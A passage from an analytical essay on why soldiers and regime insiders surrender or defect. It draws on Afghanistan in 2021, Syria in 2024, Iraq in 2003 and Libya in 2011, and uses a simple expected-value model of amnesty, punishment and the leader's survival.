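Major Imam Shah Zafari, a district police chief in Wardak province, received more than ten calls before he surrendered his command centre on 11 May. After the Taliban provided a car to take him home to Kabul, a committee member phoned to assure him that the government would not imprison him, because the Taliban had enough power inside it to get him released. The caller offered protection from Zafari's own side as well as from the Taliban, which lowers *P*, the penalty for capture. He also let Zafari know how weak the government had become.

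The Taliban filmed surrenders and spread the recordings on social media so that other garrisons would hear about these deals, as TRT World's *The Taliban is convincing Afghan forces not to fight them* describes. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, found that each surrender made the Taliban's messages more credible and helped bring about the next. The Taliban also publicised what happened to men who refused. Wahidullah Zindani, who held an outpost in Laghman with nine men, told a reporter in May that he had refused to surrender. Four days later the Taliban overran the outpost, killing one police officer and capturing Zindani and others. Within hours they released a video in which a Taliban commander taunted one of the men as he lay bandaged on a mattress.

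### The order in which the districts fell

Clark (2021), in *Menace, Negotiation, Attack*, counted 197 district centres that the Taliban took and held between 1 May and mid-July, which gave them just over half of the country's total. They pushed first in the north, where resistance to their rule had been strongest in the 1990s. They also targeted border crossings, depriving the government of much of the $4 million a day it had been collecting in customs duties, and left the provincial capitals for later. Clark and Ali, in *A Quarter of Afghanistan’s Districts Fall to the Taleban*, read the northern offensive as a pre-emptive strike to keep an opposition from organising. Soldiers and militias can also coordinate on fighting back, and the Taliban struck first where they were most likely to do so.

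Haibatullah Alizai, the former Afghan army chief, told SIGAR that he had sent support to Helmand in the south because he expected it to fall first and thought he could control the north. Long War Journal (2021), which tracked the war district by district, listed ten districts that went from government to Taliban control without any sign of a contest.

In the south-eastern province of Paktia, 11 of the 14 districts fell to the Taliban within six days. Ruttig and Sadat (2021), in *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat*, found that the Taliban had announced an amnesty for government forces over loudspeakers at mosques near the bases, by word of mouth and on social media. Pro-Taliban accounts also threatened to kill those who refused and taunted the soldiers that nobody had come to help them during a month of siege. The Taliban also contacted soldiers' mothers. A six-member commission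 had designed the campaign and kept the various Taliban commanders to it, which matters because a promise of safety gives little protection if the nearest commander ignores it.

Mirzaka fell first, on 19 June, after a ten-day siege and heavy fighting, despite a largely pro-government population and a relatively large garrison. The army base in Ahmadkhel fell the next day, and Dzadzi Aryub the day after that. By 23 June the Taliban could take the police headquarters and army base in Tsamkanai without a fight. There was more heavy fighting in Sayed Karam on 24 June, so the offer alone does not explain the Taliban's advance. The defenders of Zurmat held out for almost two months and agreed to withdraw on 2 July, when most of the surrounding districts had already fallen.

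Departures also spread from one force to another. A former senior official told SIGAR that the Taliban had offered forgiveness and 5,000 afghanis in travel money to police who had not been paid, and that the police abandoned their posts. The soldiers beside them assumed that the police had made a deal and that they themselves would be slaughtered, so they ran too. In Herat, the Taliban negotiated the resignation of the governor, senior security officials and hundreds of troops in a single night in August. A more junior officer at the interior ministry in Kabul said he was ashamed, and asked what a small person like him should do if such a senior official gave up.

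A helicopter squadron commander arrived in Kabul on 14 August, the day before the Taliban entered, to defend the city with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots. He told SIGAR that as soon as President Ashraf Ghani fled the country, anyone who could fly an aircraft left for Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. The denial argument depends on specialists such as pilots, but these pilots left only after their leader had.

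### What else brought down the Afghan army

SIGAR counts the Taliban's campaign as only one of six short-term causes of the Afghan army's collapse. The Americans flew 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 but cut back sharply after the Doha agreement. Ghani kept replacing commanders with loyalists and had no national plan for the war until late July 2021. He also scattered his troops across small posts that he could no longer supply. Soldiers without water or ammunition might have surrendered to anyone who agreed to spare them. Some units left on orders, and a resident of Faizabad, a provincial capital in the north, said the city fell because the central government had told the army not to fight. SIGAR relied on interviews with former Afghan officials, many of whom blame each other, because the US defence and state departments mostly declined to answer its questions.

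Losing one group of specialists did cripple the Afghan air force. Three quarters of its American-contracted mechanics left between April and June 2021. Contractors had been able to repair a damaged Black Hawk helicopter within 24 hours, but after June it had to go to Dubai for weeks or months. This is close to the effect described in the denial argument, but the contractors left because Washington decided to withdraw them, and an amnesty played no part.

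Some of the best troops did not believe the Taliban's promises. When a commander ordered a special forces unit at a border crossing in Kandahar province not to fire, an officer in the unit protested that the Taliban would kill them if they surrendered. The men changed into civilian clothes and fled.

Their suspicion was reasonable. Clark reported in July 2021 that the Taliban had sent some surrendered soldiers home with guarantees or money and had shot or imprisoned others, although such accounts were hard to verify. SIGAR likewise found that in some places the Taliban left surrendered men alone, while in others they later targeted people they knew had served. Reprisals after a victory come too late to change the defeated army's decision to surrender, but they give other armies a reason to keep fighting.

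### Syria in 2024

Assad's army survived the slow departures of 2011 to 2015 but collapsed in less than two weeks in late 2024. Rebel factions led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) attacked in the north-west on 27 November and had taken Aleppo, the second-largest city, by 1 December. Hama fell on 5 December, Homs on 7 December and Damascus on 8 December, according to EUAA.

On 1 December the rebels' joint command called on army officers, and the commanders of divisions and brigades in every Syrian city, to defect. According to Enab Baladi's *Syrian opposition sends messages to SDF and regime* (2024), the command promised safe passage to rebel-held territory for any officer who wanted to lay down his arms. It told the officers that they had seen their army collapse and that the wise learn from others before it is too late. The message combined an offer of safety with news of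 what others were doing, and unlike Hijab in 2012, the rebels had just captured a city as proof. They also offered the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, a separate army with fighters in Aleppo, a safe way out to the north-east with their weapons.

The speed of the collapse does not prove that many officers accepted amnesty, because Assad's forces were also retreating on several fronts. DW's *Syria updates* (2024) carried reports from both sides that government troops were withdrawing from Homs as the rebels entered. From outside, an ordered retreat looks much like a mass desertion, and one can turn into the other. A soldier whose unit pulls back for the third time in a week learns much the same about the leader's chances as one who hears that his colonel has defected.

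The rebels' general amnesty cannot explain the collapse either, because it came afterwards. On 8 December, after Damascus fell, the HTS leader Ahmed al-Sharaa told his fighters not to pursue soldiers who fled or harm those who put down their weapons, according to Ahram Online's *Syrian armed factions grant amnesty to army conscripts after toppling Bashar Al-Assad* (2024). The New Arab's *HTS-led coalition announces general amnesty for Assad soldiers* (2024) dates the amnesty for conscripts to the next day.

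Assad's allies were also in no position to rescue him again, because Hezbollah had just fought a damaging war with Israel and Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Michigan Public's *First public comments attributed to ousted Assad* (2024) reports a statement in which Assad purportedly said that he arrived at an airbase in Latakia on 8 December to find that his army had withdrawn from every front. He also purportedly said that he had never considered stepping down and that nobody had suggested it. A deposed ruler has obvious reasons to say so, but if it is true, Assad wanted to keep fighting and had run out of people to fight for him.

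### How the new rulers treated Assad's soldiers

In December 2024 Syria's new authorities asked former soldiers and police to hand in their weapons and register. ABC News' *Syrian soldiers distance themselves from Assad in return for promised amnesty* describes hundreds of them reporting to the former headquarters of Assad's party in Damascus, where they answered questions about crimes against civilians in exchange for the promised amnesty. Kamal Merhej, a 28-year-old soldier, queued among several hundred men in Latakia, in the heartland of Assad's Alawite minority. He told AFP that after nine years in the army he wanted to get on with his life without anyone giving him orders (Arab News, *‘We’re all Syrians’*). The amnesty covered all former soldiers who had not engaged in crimes against humanity, according to Rudaw's *‘We all make mistakes’*.

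The peace on the coast ended in March 2025, when armed Assad loyalists attacked the new government's forces there. Fighters on the government's side then killed hundreds of Alawites, most of them civilians. Al-Sharaa could order his men to spare former soldiers, but he evidently could not make every armed group obey, and Alawite officers who had handed in their rifles in December had no way to defend themselves.

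### Protest and the kind of disloyalty it produces

Cross-national research deals mostly with uprisings, and it measures the effect of the opposition's methods rather than of amnesty offers. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that earlier results were mixed partly because researchers had grouped different forms of disloyalty together. Treating these separately, they found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, to criticise the regime or speak up for the opposition, and to withdraw their support from the regime. Desertion and switching sides were more likely during violent campaigns. They attribute the difference to the burdens that repression, fighting and exit place on security forces in each kind of campaign. That fits the evidence from Syria that fear triggered desertion more effectively than conscience did.

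In *Under pressure*, a 2025 conference paper, Adrian del Rio combined worldwide data on political and military divisions with data on protest campaigns from 1970 to 2022. He found that mass protests led members of the elite to defect when the protests were nonviolent and drew in several social groups. He argues that such a movement gives defectors somewhere safe to go and a base for winning votes later. When civilians defected, autocrats were more likely to concede democratic reforms, while military defections more often led to an abrupt change of regime.

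Neither finding establishes causation, since protesters may stay peaceful where they already expect soldiers to hold back. Del Rio's explanation also fits ministers better than network engineers, who rarely plan to run for office. The result on shirking is more useful to an outsider who only needs technical work to stop. But colleagues may not notice that an engineer is working slowly, in which case his shirking won't lower their thresholds.

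## Asking whole armies to surrender: Iraq in 2003

A commander who surrenders his whole unit spares his men from having to guess what everyone else will do. In 2003 the United States and its allies asked commanders throughout the Iraqi army to do this. For months before invading Iraq to overthrow its president, Saddam Hussein, they urged his more than 350,000 troops not to fight.

American planners wanted Iraqi units to capitulate partly because they meant to use them afterwards. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground invasion, expected to rely on the Iraqi army and police to keep order once Saddam had gone. The coalition invaded with about 145,000 troops, less than half the number in an earlier plan, partly because planners assumed that the Iraqi army would not resist. General Peter Pace, the second most senior American officer, estimated that the regime would fall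 in under a month, assuming that intelligence reports of large-scale Iraqi capitulations were right.

These details come from *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (2007), by Stephen Hosmer of RAND, an American research organisation. He relied mainly on interviews with and interrogations of senior Iraqi officers and officials. The US Air Force paid for the study, which matters a little because Hosmer gives air attack much of the credit for the weak resistance.

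### How the coalition delivered the offer

American and British aircraft had patrolled no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq for about twelve years, so they could start dropping leaflets in October 2002, months before the war. In December the Americans added radio broadcasts from cargo planes fitted with transmitters, and printed the frequencies on some of the leaflets. Haulman (2003), in *USAF Psychological Operations, 1990-2003*, an official Air Force history, notes that these planes at first stayed out of Iraqi airspace, and that the coalition reached listeners north of Baghdad from ground stations in Kurdish-held territory.

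The planes broadcast at night. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Military's 'Weapon of Mass Persuasion'*, the crews played hour-long tapes that opened with Arabic and Western music, then urged Iraqi soldiers to go home, surrender or at least hold their fire. The tapes also asked soldiers why they should sacrifice themselves for a regime that stole the country's wealth while its people starved.

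The coalition contacted Iraq's leaders individually by e-mail, text message, fax and telephone. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a history of the campaign by Friedman, a retired American sergeant major, quotes a NATO journal article on why e-mail suited them. Most Baath Party leaders were online in early 2003, though Iraq had only about 60 internet cafes and few ordinary Iraqis could afford the $25 for a home connection. The messages described the consequences of continued support for Saddam, both for Iraq and for the recipient personally.

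On 19 March, the day before the ground invasion, the coalition dropped two million leaflets with the first specific instructions for surrendering. Troops were to park their vehicles in a square and stand at least half a mile away. Officers could keep their sidearms, but everyone else had to disarm completely. The leaflets also asked soldiers not to harm civilians, set fire to oil fields or use weapons of mass destruction. That day 17 Iraqi soldiers crossed into Kuwait and surrendered.

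A unit could follow the instructions only if its commander took charge, because forming a square took more than one tank crew. The commander would have had to win over his officers within about a day, with Saddam's security men posted in his division. He would also have had to gather in the open the vehicles that Iraqi units were scattering to protect them from air attack, and trust American pilots to recognise the signal. It was much simpler for a soldier to go home, which he could do alone.

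Sources disagree about how many leaflets the coalition dropped. Hosmer gives 19 million before the invasion and 31 million during the fighting. Haulman gives 12 million and 25 million, though his first figure comes from a magazine report that may predate the last drops. The Los Angeles Times reported about 17 million by 19 March. A thesis that Friedman quotes gives over 80 million for March alone, which is inconsistent with the other figures. By Hosmer's figures, the coalition dropped more than 140 leaflets for every Iraqi soldier, although many were for civilians. Some went astray, including 600,000 dropped during sandstorms on a day when the wind passed 50 miles an hour.

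### The surrender passes of 1991

The Americans had reason to expect a good response. In 1991, when they led a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, they dropped some 29 million leaflets, and more than 80,000 Iraqis surrendered. Haulman reports that most of the prisoners carried leaflets that could serve as safe-conduct passes, and that by one estimate the messages influenced about 70 per cent of the prisoners. The Americans often warned Iraqi troops of a bombing and then carried it out, which gave the troops a reason to believe later leaflets.

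The leaflets found on prisoners don't show that leaflets persuaded them to surrender, because a soldier who had decided to surrender for any other reason would also have every reason to carry one as a pass. Hosmer (1996), in *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars, 1941-1991*, compared the Gulf War with Korea and Vietnam and found that intense or skilful propaganda did not necessarily produce mass surrender. Soldiers consistently surrendered or deserted in large numbers when they had been under sustained attack, had run short of food, and faced a ground assault that came in time to exploit their collapsing morale.

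Even in 1991, more Iraqi soldiers deserted than surrendered. By Hosmer's count, about 40 per cent of the roughly 400,000 troops in and around Kuwait, some 160,000 men, had deserted after weeks of bombing and before the ground offensive. That was nearly twice as many as the coalition took prisoner.

### An army that went home

Almost nobody capitulated in 2003. The coalition took only about 7,000 prisoners, or 2 per cent of Saddam's forces. On the road to Baghdad, American troops found abandoned tanks and heaps of uniforms, and rarely met a cohesive Iraqi unit of even battalion size. The Iraqi army had largely dissolved by the time Baghdad fell on 9 April, and no organised Iraqi unit remained when the main fighting ended.

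The Al-Nida Armoured Division belonged to the Republican Guard, Saddam's better-equipped second army. It started the war with about 13,000 troops and more than 500 armoured vehicles. By the time American forces closed in on Baghdad, it had fewer than 1,000 troops and about 50 vehicles, although it had never fought American ground forces. Another division set out from near Mosul, in the north, with 7,800 men to help defend the capital. Its commander said that 50 arrived and the others had fled or died in air attacks.

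Haulman suggests that few Iraqis surrendered partly because most of the leaflets and broadcasts told them to put down their weapons and go home. If so, the coalition undermined its own request for capitulation by offering an easier option. Soldiers also preferred to go home because they wanted to look after their families, and some feared how the Americans would treat prisoners. One Republican Guard infantryman said he and his comrades believed that the Americans would kill anyone in their uniform, so they changed into civilian clothes. Another soldier reportedly offered his rifle for a shirt and a pair of trousers.

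In one case, on 4 April, the commander of a Republican Guard armoured brigade reportedly received an order to abandon his tanks south of Baghdad and have his men change into civilian clothes. Minibuses drove them to their home base near Mosul, where they quit. They left as an organised unit, as the American planners had hoped, but did not surrender to anyone.

### When punishment stopped being credible

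Saddam had relied on fear to hold his army together. During the war with Iran in the 1980s his security services often executed deserters, sometimes along with their relatives. In 1991 he posted death squads behind his own lines, and just before the 2003 invasion deserters still risked having an ear cut off. Hosmer argues that this deterrent failed because soldiers thought Saddam would fall and no longer expected eventual punishment, and because their officers stopped enforcing discipline.

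The earlier inequality treated *P*, the cost of capture, as fixed. In Iraq it depended on *q*, the leader's chance of survival, because a man whom the security services caught or identified might never be punished if Saddam fell first. For the guarded route and the trusted promise, *e* = 0.7, *c* = 0.8, *S* = 60, and *P* and *L* are both 100. If a captured soldier loses nothing once the leader has fallen, his expected loss from capture is 0.3 × 100 × *q*, or 30*q*, instead of 30. He leaves if 33.6 is greater than 30*q* + 100*q*, or when *q* is below about 0.26. When punishment was certain to follow capture, the threshold was 0.04. With the same promise from the coalition, a soldier who gave Saddam a one in ten chance of survival would therefore stay if punishment was certain and leave if it would lapse with the regime.

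This exaggerates the change, because some punishment was immediate. The Fedayeen Saddam, a militia under Saddam's son Uday, hunted deserters, and soldiers took their weapons home for protection. But the militia was soon busy fighting the Americans, and some of its own men ran away.

Soldiers therefore looked for signs that the Americans meant to remove Saddam. Some doubted it when the bombers spared his palaces, and became more confident when bombs hit Baath Party headquarters. They had reason to be careful, because in 1991 the Americans had let Saddam crush the uprisings that followed the Gulf War.

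Officers had also been concealing what they thought. On 16 March 2003 Saddam gathered about 150 generals near Baghdad, and one after another they assured him that their men would fight. Kareem Saadoun, an air force general, declared that he was ready to die. He said afterwards that every speaker had been lying and that they all knew they would lose. The meeting fits Kuran's account of hidden opinions, although a general talking to reporters after a defeat has reason to say he never believed in the cause.

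Once the war began, men could see each other leaving. Colonel A. T. Said commanded 150 Republican Guard troops at a bridge north of Baghdad. On 19 March, before anyone had fired a shot, the officer who monitored the unit's loyalty deserted. After that, groups of five or six left every day, and more went once the heavy air strikes began. Said told those who asked that he would soon join them. By 5 April he had five soldiers left.

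Colonel Abdul Kareem Abdul Razzaq was defending a road junction on the edge of Baghdad with 1,500 men. When the Americans had taken the airport and only 600 of his men remained, he described the situation to them and asked what they should do. Nearly all of them wanted to go home, so he ordered a retreat. The meeting reached everyone at once, as the loudspeaker in the canteen did, but the coalition could not have called it from outside.

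Some men also stayed at their posts because of the news they heard. The information minister claimed that Iraqi troops had retaken the airport, and morale in one Republican Guard unit soared until American tanks drove through southern Baghdad. In Amarah, in the south, an army unit began to fall apart on 3 April, when its soldiers heard that the Americans had reached Baghdad. Its food supply stopped the next day.

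The hardest fighting came from people outside the regular army. The Fedayeen were widely hated and may have expected reprisals if Saddam fell. Baath Party militiamen stood to lose their positions, and thousands of foreign volunteers had come to Iraq to fight the invaders. An offer of safety is worth least to men who expect revenge from their neighbours, because the army making the offer can promise only that its own troops will not attack them.

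### What the leaflets added

Hosmer concludes that the appeals to surrender apparently had little direct effect, though the appeals to abandon weapons and go home may have had some, since huge numbers of soldiers did so. But the Iraqis he studied mainly cited air strikes, ground attacks and the lack of any reason to die for Saddam. Haulman, by contrast, counts persuading very large numbers of soldiers to go home as the campaign's biggest contribution. He was writing within weeks of the fall of Baghdad, and his evidence is largely that the soldiers' behaviour matched the message.

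Soldiers in the Amarah unit deserted like the rest, though they had hardly any contact with the campaign. One of the unit's colonels said that few of his men owned radios and that security agents collected the leaflets before the soldiers could read them. Their desertion suggests that soldiers did not need the message to desert.

Where leaflets did have an effect, it may have come more from their delivery than from their wording. The commander of the Al-Nida Division said that accurate drops convinced his troops that American pilots knew exactly where they were and so could bomb them. He said soldiers who saw the leaflets and survived the air strikes that followed believed what they had read. The leaflets persuaded these men that staying was dangerous, but may have done little to convince them that surrender was safe.

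A loudspeaker appeal at Nasiriyah on 25 March had a quicker result. According to a later RAND report quoted by Friedman, an American team told paramilitary fighters that they would be bombed unless they surrendered, and the fighters began following its instructions within ten minutes. The threat was immediate, and the fighters knew whom they could surrender to. This is only one incident, reported by the winning side, but the fighters were among the most committed men in Iraq.

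Several things make the effect of leaflets hard to isolate from the rest:

- The coalition dropped leaflets on the same troops that it bombed, often within days, and intended each to reinforce the other. Nobody set aside comparable units to receive only one of them.
- A soldier who goes home because of a leaflet leaves behind the same empty tank as one who goes home because his sergeant has gone.
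- Most of the testimony comes from senior officers after a humiliating defeat. They had reason to blame American technology, and to say that they had let their men go out of mercy.
- The main interviews with ordinary soldiers covered about 30 prisoners, nearly all of them enlisted men. They belonged to the 2 per cent whom the coalition captured, so they may say little about those who reached home.

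Those few prisoners said that small groups of soldiers had decided to surrender on their own, without orders from higher headquarters. The coalition's attempt to arrange capitulation through commanders evidently had not reached these soldiers.

### Calls that sounded like a trap

The private approaches to senior Iraqis failed because the callers spoke such fluent Arabic that the people who answered did not believe they were Americans. The Iraqis assumed that Saddam's security services were testing their loyalty and refused to cooperate.

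Refusing was sensible even for a general who wanted Saddam gone. Agreeing could mean torture and death if the call was a test, and he lost little by refusing a genuine one, because he could still desert in civilian clothes three weeks later. Security services can test loyalty by faking an offer that requires an answer, but an insider can accept an invitation to walk away without telling anybody. An outsider who wants a scientist or engineer to stop work may therefore do better not to ask for a reply.

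As a side effect, the calls made it harder for Iraqi officials to communicate just before the war, because they became so nervous that they used their telephones less or not at all. Press reports that Washington was seeking deals with Iraqi commanders also spread distrust among the officers. One former colonel thought that the faxes and e-mails had a big impact because they showed commanders how far the Americans had penetrated their communications. Those lines went dead ten days before the invasion.

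Once the fighting began, Arabic speakers with Egyptian and Lebanese accents broke into the Iraqi army's own radio network and announced the capture of one place after another. The general in charge of Baghdad's missile defences said this did the most damage. His superiors had forbidden him to reply, and his crews could no longer talk to each other. The announcements he described told his men that Iraq was losing, which bears on *q*. He did not mention any promise.

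Some Iraqis suspected that the Americans had bribed the generals. One major told The Sunday Times he believed most commanders gave in for money, since Saddam had kept them loyal with cash, palaces and land. Saddam also blamed traitors among his commanders rather than his own plan.

### The officers who expected to be called back

The instructions of 19 March covered vehicles and weapons but not careers. Some officers nevertheless assumed they would keep their privileged positions under whoever ruled next. Lieutenant Colonel Amer Abdullah al-Rubaie, a special forces instructor, said they had all thought they would return to their posts and help stabilise the country. Hosmer does not trace this expectation to the leaflets. It may have come from the coalition's general claim to be fighting Saddam and not Iraqis. It was also close to what American commanders had planned.

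The Americans then changed course. In May 2003 Paul Bremer took charge of the Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed occupied Iraq. His first order, "De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society", dated 16 May, banned full members of the Baath Party from all public employment, including the new army. The party had roughly 40,000 full members, out of perhaps two million Iraqis with some connection to it. His second order, dated 23 May, dissolved Iraq's military organisations.

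Walter Slocombe, a senior official in the Coalition Provisional Authority, argued that there was no army left to keep. Soldiers had taken what they could carry, and looters had then stripped the bases down to the pipes and kitchen tiles. Recalling the troops, he wrote, would have produced 500,000 refugees in need of food and shelter, not a disciplined force. This is a good reason not to order everyone back to barracks, but a weaker reason to formally dismiss them, because officers could have waited at home for a recall.

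Jay Garner, the retired general who had run the occupation before Bremer, thought dissolving the army was a mistake. It put hundreds of thousands of breadwinners out of work and gave the insurgents potential recruits. He also warned Bremer that the order on the Baath Party would drive 30,000 to 50,000 people underground.

From a soldier's point of view, the coalition had kept its word in a narrow sense. It had told him to go home, and in most cases it left him alone when he did. But he had no army to go back to, and an officer who was a full party member could not work for the state. The men who had done what the leaflets asked received no more than the men who fought.

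### The link to the insurgency

Attacks on the occupation forces began within months and grew into a war that lasted years. Hosmer thinks the two orders contributed by creating groups of humiliated and unemployed men. He writes that the order on the Baath Party was "undoubtedly" an additional reason for some former regime members to take up arms. This is an informed judgement, as he does not count how many insurgents had lost their jobs because of the orders.

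Other evidence suggests that the orders did not start the insurgency. Former Iraqi military sources said that Fedayeen, Baath militiamen and foreign fighters who had regrouped after the fall of Baghdad carried out most of the attacks in 2003. Before the war Saddam had armed loyalists, scattered weapons around the country and emptied the prisons, though Hosmer found no plan for a guerrilla war. The coalition had too few soldiers to guard the arms dumps and borders, or to stop the looting that lost it much of the public's goodwill. Hosmer believes that some armed resistance was probably inevitable whatever the coalition did about the army. But he thinks the resistance need not have gained such a strong foothold if the coalition had used more troops and provoked Iraqis less.

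It also mattered that Iraqi soldiers deserted en masse instead of surrendering as units. If divisions had capitulated, the coalition would have had lists of names, weapons in known places, and officers who could still give orders. Mass desertion won the battle just as quickly, with 109 American soldiers killed in action by the end of April, but it left the coalition without the Iraqi forces it had counted on and with little idea where their members were. The coalition identified, vetted and detained only a small fraction of the potential insurgents. Those still at large included specialists from a directorate of the Iraqi intelligence service whose job had been to build bombs for assassinations and demolitions, and who could still offer their skills to someone other than Saddam.

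## Whether insiders can believe the promise: Libya and the limits of immunity

The Iraqi officers who went home expecting a recall had no written promise, and Bremer's order against the Baath Party ended their careers. A written promise might not have saved them. People who promise an insider safety want something from him now, but he needs them to keep their word later, when they may no longer want anything from him. By then they may have lost the struggle for power, or won it without gaining control of their own fighters. A foreign court may also try him regardless of what they promised.

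### Why a sincere promise can still fail

If a rebel council jails an officer who defected to it during the war, other officers hear about it and stay with the regime. After the leader falls, the council has nobody left to win over, so breaking its promise of immunity does it much less harm. Keeping the promise also becomes harder, because victims want trials and the council's own fighters resent seeing a late defector keep his house. A council that made the promise sincerely in March may therefore have good reason to break it in November, and the officer can foresee this when the promise is made.

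Some new governments have reasons to keep their word. They may need an insider's skills, which makes an engineer who can run a power grid safer than an interrogator. They may also depend on a foreign donor who insists on the amnesty, or worry about amnestied soldiers who still have their weapons. But many promises fail after the danger has passed. The Taliban later targeted some of the soldiers who had surrendered to them, and Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel was killed within days of returning to Iraq on a promise of pardon.

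The inequality in the earlier section treated *c*, the chance that the promiser keeps his word, as separate from *q*, the leader's chance of survival. For an amnesty from the opposition they are linked, because the opposition can honour the amnesty only if it wins. If an officer escapes and the leader survives, no court in his country will recognise the amnesty. With a good route and a trusted promise, the value of leaving therefore falls from 33.2 to 43.2 × (1 − *q*) − 10, and he leaves only if *q* is below 0.23. Asylum abroad protects him even if the leader survives, so an equally trusted offer of asylum would still persuade him to leave if *q* is below 0.33. An officer who gives the leader a 30 per cent chance of survival would accept the asylum but refuse the amnesty.

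| Who makes the promise | What they can do while the leader is in power | What they cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign government | Let the insider in, pay him, lift its own sanctions | The courts of his own country, international courts, or its own independent prosecutors |
| Rebel authority | Order its fighters to spare him, and guide him through territory it holds | That it will win, that other armed groups will obey, or that a later government will agree |
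| Opposition parliament | Pass or publish the text of a law | Any court or police force to apply the law while the leader controls them |

### Moussa Koussa

Several of these parties made offers in Libya in 2011. An uprising began that February against Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled for 42 years. Rebels in the eastern city of Benghazi formed a National Transitional Council, and in March a coalition of Western and Arab states started bombing Gaddafi's forces.

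Moussa Koussa was Gaddafi's foreign minister and had been his intelligence chief for many years. The US Treasury blocked his property on 15 March 2011. He arrived in Britain on 30 March. The Treasury took him off its sanctions list on 4 April, according to the Federal Register's *Unblocking of Specially Designated National and Blocked Person* (2011).

David Cohen, who ran the Treasury's sanctions work, said Koussa's case should encourage others to abandon Gaddafi, and he promised more sanctions within days against those who stayed, as SBS News' *US lifts Koussa sanctions* reported. Removal from the sanctions list normally takes far longer. In Ferrari (2011), *Moussa Koussa, OFAC SDN List Removal in Record Time*, a lawyer who handles such cases complained that other people languish on the list for years, and took Koussa's removal as proof of how political the process is. His clients were among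 those waiting, but he had a point. Washington's ability to act quickly for a defector was good news for officials in Tripoli, though it could presumably change its mind just as quickly.

On the same day, the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that Britain was offering Koussa no immunity from British or international justice. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary updates Parliament on Africa and the Middle East* records that Koussa had flown from Tunisia of his own accord and told the British authorities shortly before he left. Officials refused him formal leave to enter because of an EU travel ban but admitted him temporarily.

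Hague also set out how Britain would treat anyone else who left Gaddafi and came to talk:

- Officials would treat them with respect and consider their immigration cases on the merits.
- The government would discuss with its partners whether to lift their sanctions, though this would not be "any form of immunity whatsoever".
- If the police wanted to question them about the regime's crimes, ministers would not stand in the way.

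The police already wanted to question Koussa. In 1988 a bomb had destroyed an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people, and American officials suspected Koussa of arranging it. The World noted that he was also accused over the killing of a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher, outside the Libyan embassy in London in 1984. While Hague was speaking, his officials were meeting Scottish prosecutors and police about an interview. The Herald reported that the interview took place three days later, when Koussa was believed to be in a government safe house.

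Hague told Parliament that these investigations were entirely independent of the government, so ministers could not have guaranteed Koussa immunity from prosecution even if they had wanted to. They also had no control over the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Daily Beast's *No Immunity for Gaddafi's Aide* reports that the ICC's prosecutor had listed Koussa among the men who controlled forces suspected of crimes against humanity.

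Koussa did well. The EU soon unfroze his assets too, as RFE/RL's *Libya's Moussa Koussa Removed From EU Sanctions List* reported. He was free to travel and left for Qatar in mid-April, and no British court ever tried him. Someone still in Gaddafi's government might have been encouraged by this, or might have noticed mainly that detectives were waiting. Insiders in Tripoli were also hearing a different account from Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam, who told the BBC that Koussa had not defected and was in London for medical treatment.

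### Whether relief from sanctions moved anyone

Soon after clearing Koussa, the U.S. Treasury Department froze the assets of five more senior Libyans: the prime minister, the oil minister, the finance minister, the head of internal security and Gaddafi's chief of staff. "They have a choice to make," Cohen said in the department's *Increasing Pressure on the Qadhafi Regime, Treasury Designates Five Senior Government Officials*. The oil minister, Shukri Ghanem, defected in May. On 21 June the Treasury announced in *OFAC Tightens Libya Sanctions* (2011) that it had cleared him, and Adam Szubin, the official in charge of the sanctions list, said the same could happen for others who distanced themselves from Gaddafi.

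Ghanem is the person this policy is most likely to have drawn out. He had seen the Americans clear Koussa, and he left only a few weeks after they froze his own assets. But he was oil minister in a country that had largely stopped exporting oil and was being bombed by foreign aircraft, so he had plenty of other reasons to leave.

The promise of relief does not explain Koussa's departure well, because the Treasury had not yet cleared any Libyan defector when he left. The freeze itself may have pushed him, but it came four days before the bombing began, so their effects cannot be separated. Some of the most important defections happened before Washington had frozen any minister's assets. Mustafa Abdel Jalil, the justice minister and later chairman of the rebel council, and Abdel Fattah Younis, the interior minister, both joined the rebels in February.

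Most of the officials on the Treasury's list did not leave either. When the Treasury cleared Koussa, the list had about 13 other senior officials, and the Treasury then added five. Only two of the roughly 19 left, but the Treasury had chosen people close to Gaddafi, who were the least likely to go. The prime minister, Al-Baghdadi al-Mahmoudi, fled to Tunisia only after the capital fell in August. Tunisia sent him back in 2012, and a Libyan court later sentenced him to death.

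In theory, relief from sanctions should work quite well for some people, because the government that offers it can deliver it without anyone's help. For the officer with a good route and a doubtful promise (*c* = 0.3), leaving was worth 6.2. Suppose the Treasury has frozen assets he values at 20, and he is 90 per cent sure of getting them back if he escapes. This adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2, which raises the threshold for *q* from 0.06 to 0.22. Doubling his trust in the original promise to 0.6 would have had the same effect. A modest benefit that he is nearly sure to receive can therefore make up for a lot of doubt about his safety.

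An offer to release frozen assets only works for people with money within reach of the American authorities. A minister may have an account in London or New York, but a soldier or a network engineer probably has nothing that Washington could freeze and later return.

### The rebel council's offer

By late August 2011 the rebels had taken Gaddafi's compound in Tripoli but had not found him. On 24 August Abdel Jalil announced that any member of Gaddafi's inner circle who killed or captured him would receive an amnesty or pardon for any crimes. A Benghazi businessman was also offering 2 million dinars ($1.3 million, according to Stabroek News). MyJoyOnline reported that a rebel spokesman, Guma el-Gamaty, said the people around Gaddafi were heavily implicated in crimes against humanity but would be immune from prosecution if they handed him over or killed him.

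The council had reason to be so generous. Abdel Jalil thought Gaddafi's forces would go on fighting until somebody caught or killed him, and the people best placed to do that were those with the most crimes to answer for. But the council could not promise amnesty for "any crimes", because the UN Security Council had referred Libya to the ICC in February. A day after the offer, Amnesty International's *Libya* (2011) pointed out that the ICC's prosecutor had already built a case against Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and the head of military intelligence, Abdallah al-Sanussi. The offer was aimed at men like al-Sanussi, but a pardon from the council could not have ended the ICC's case against him.

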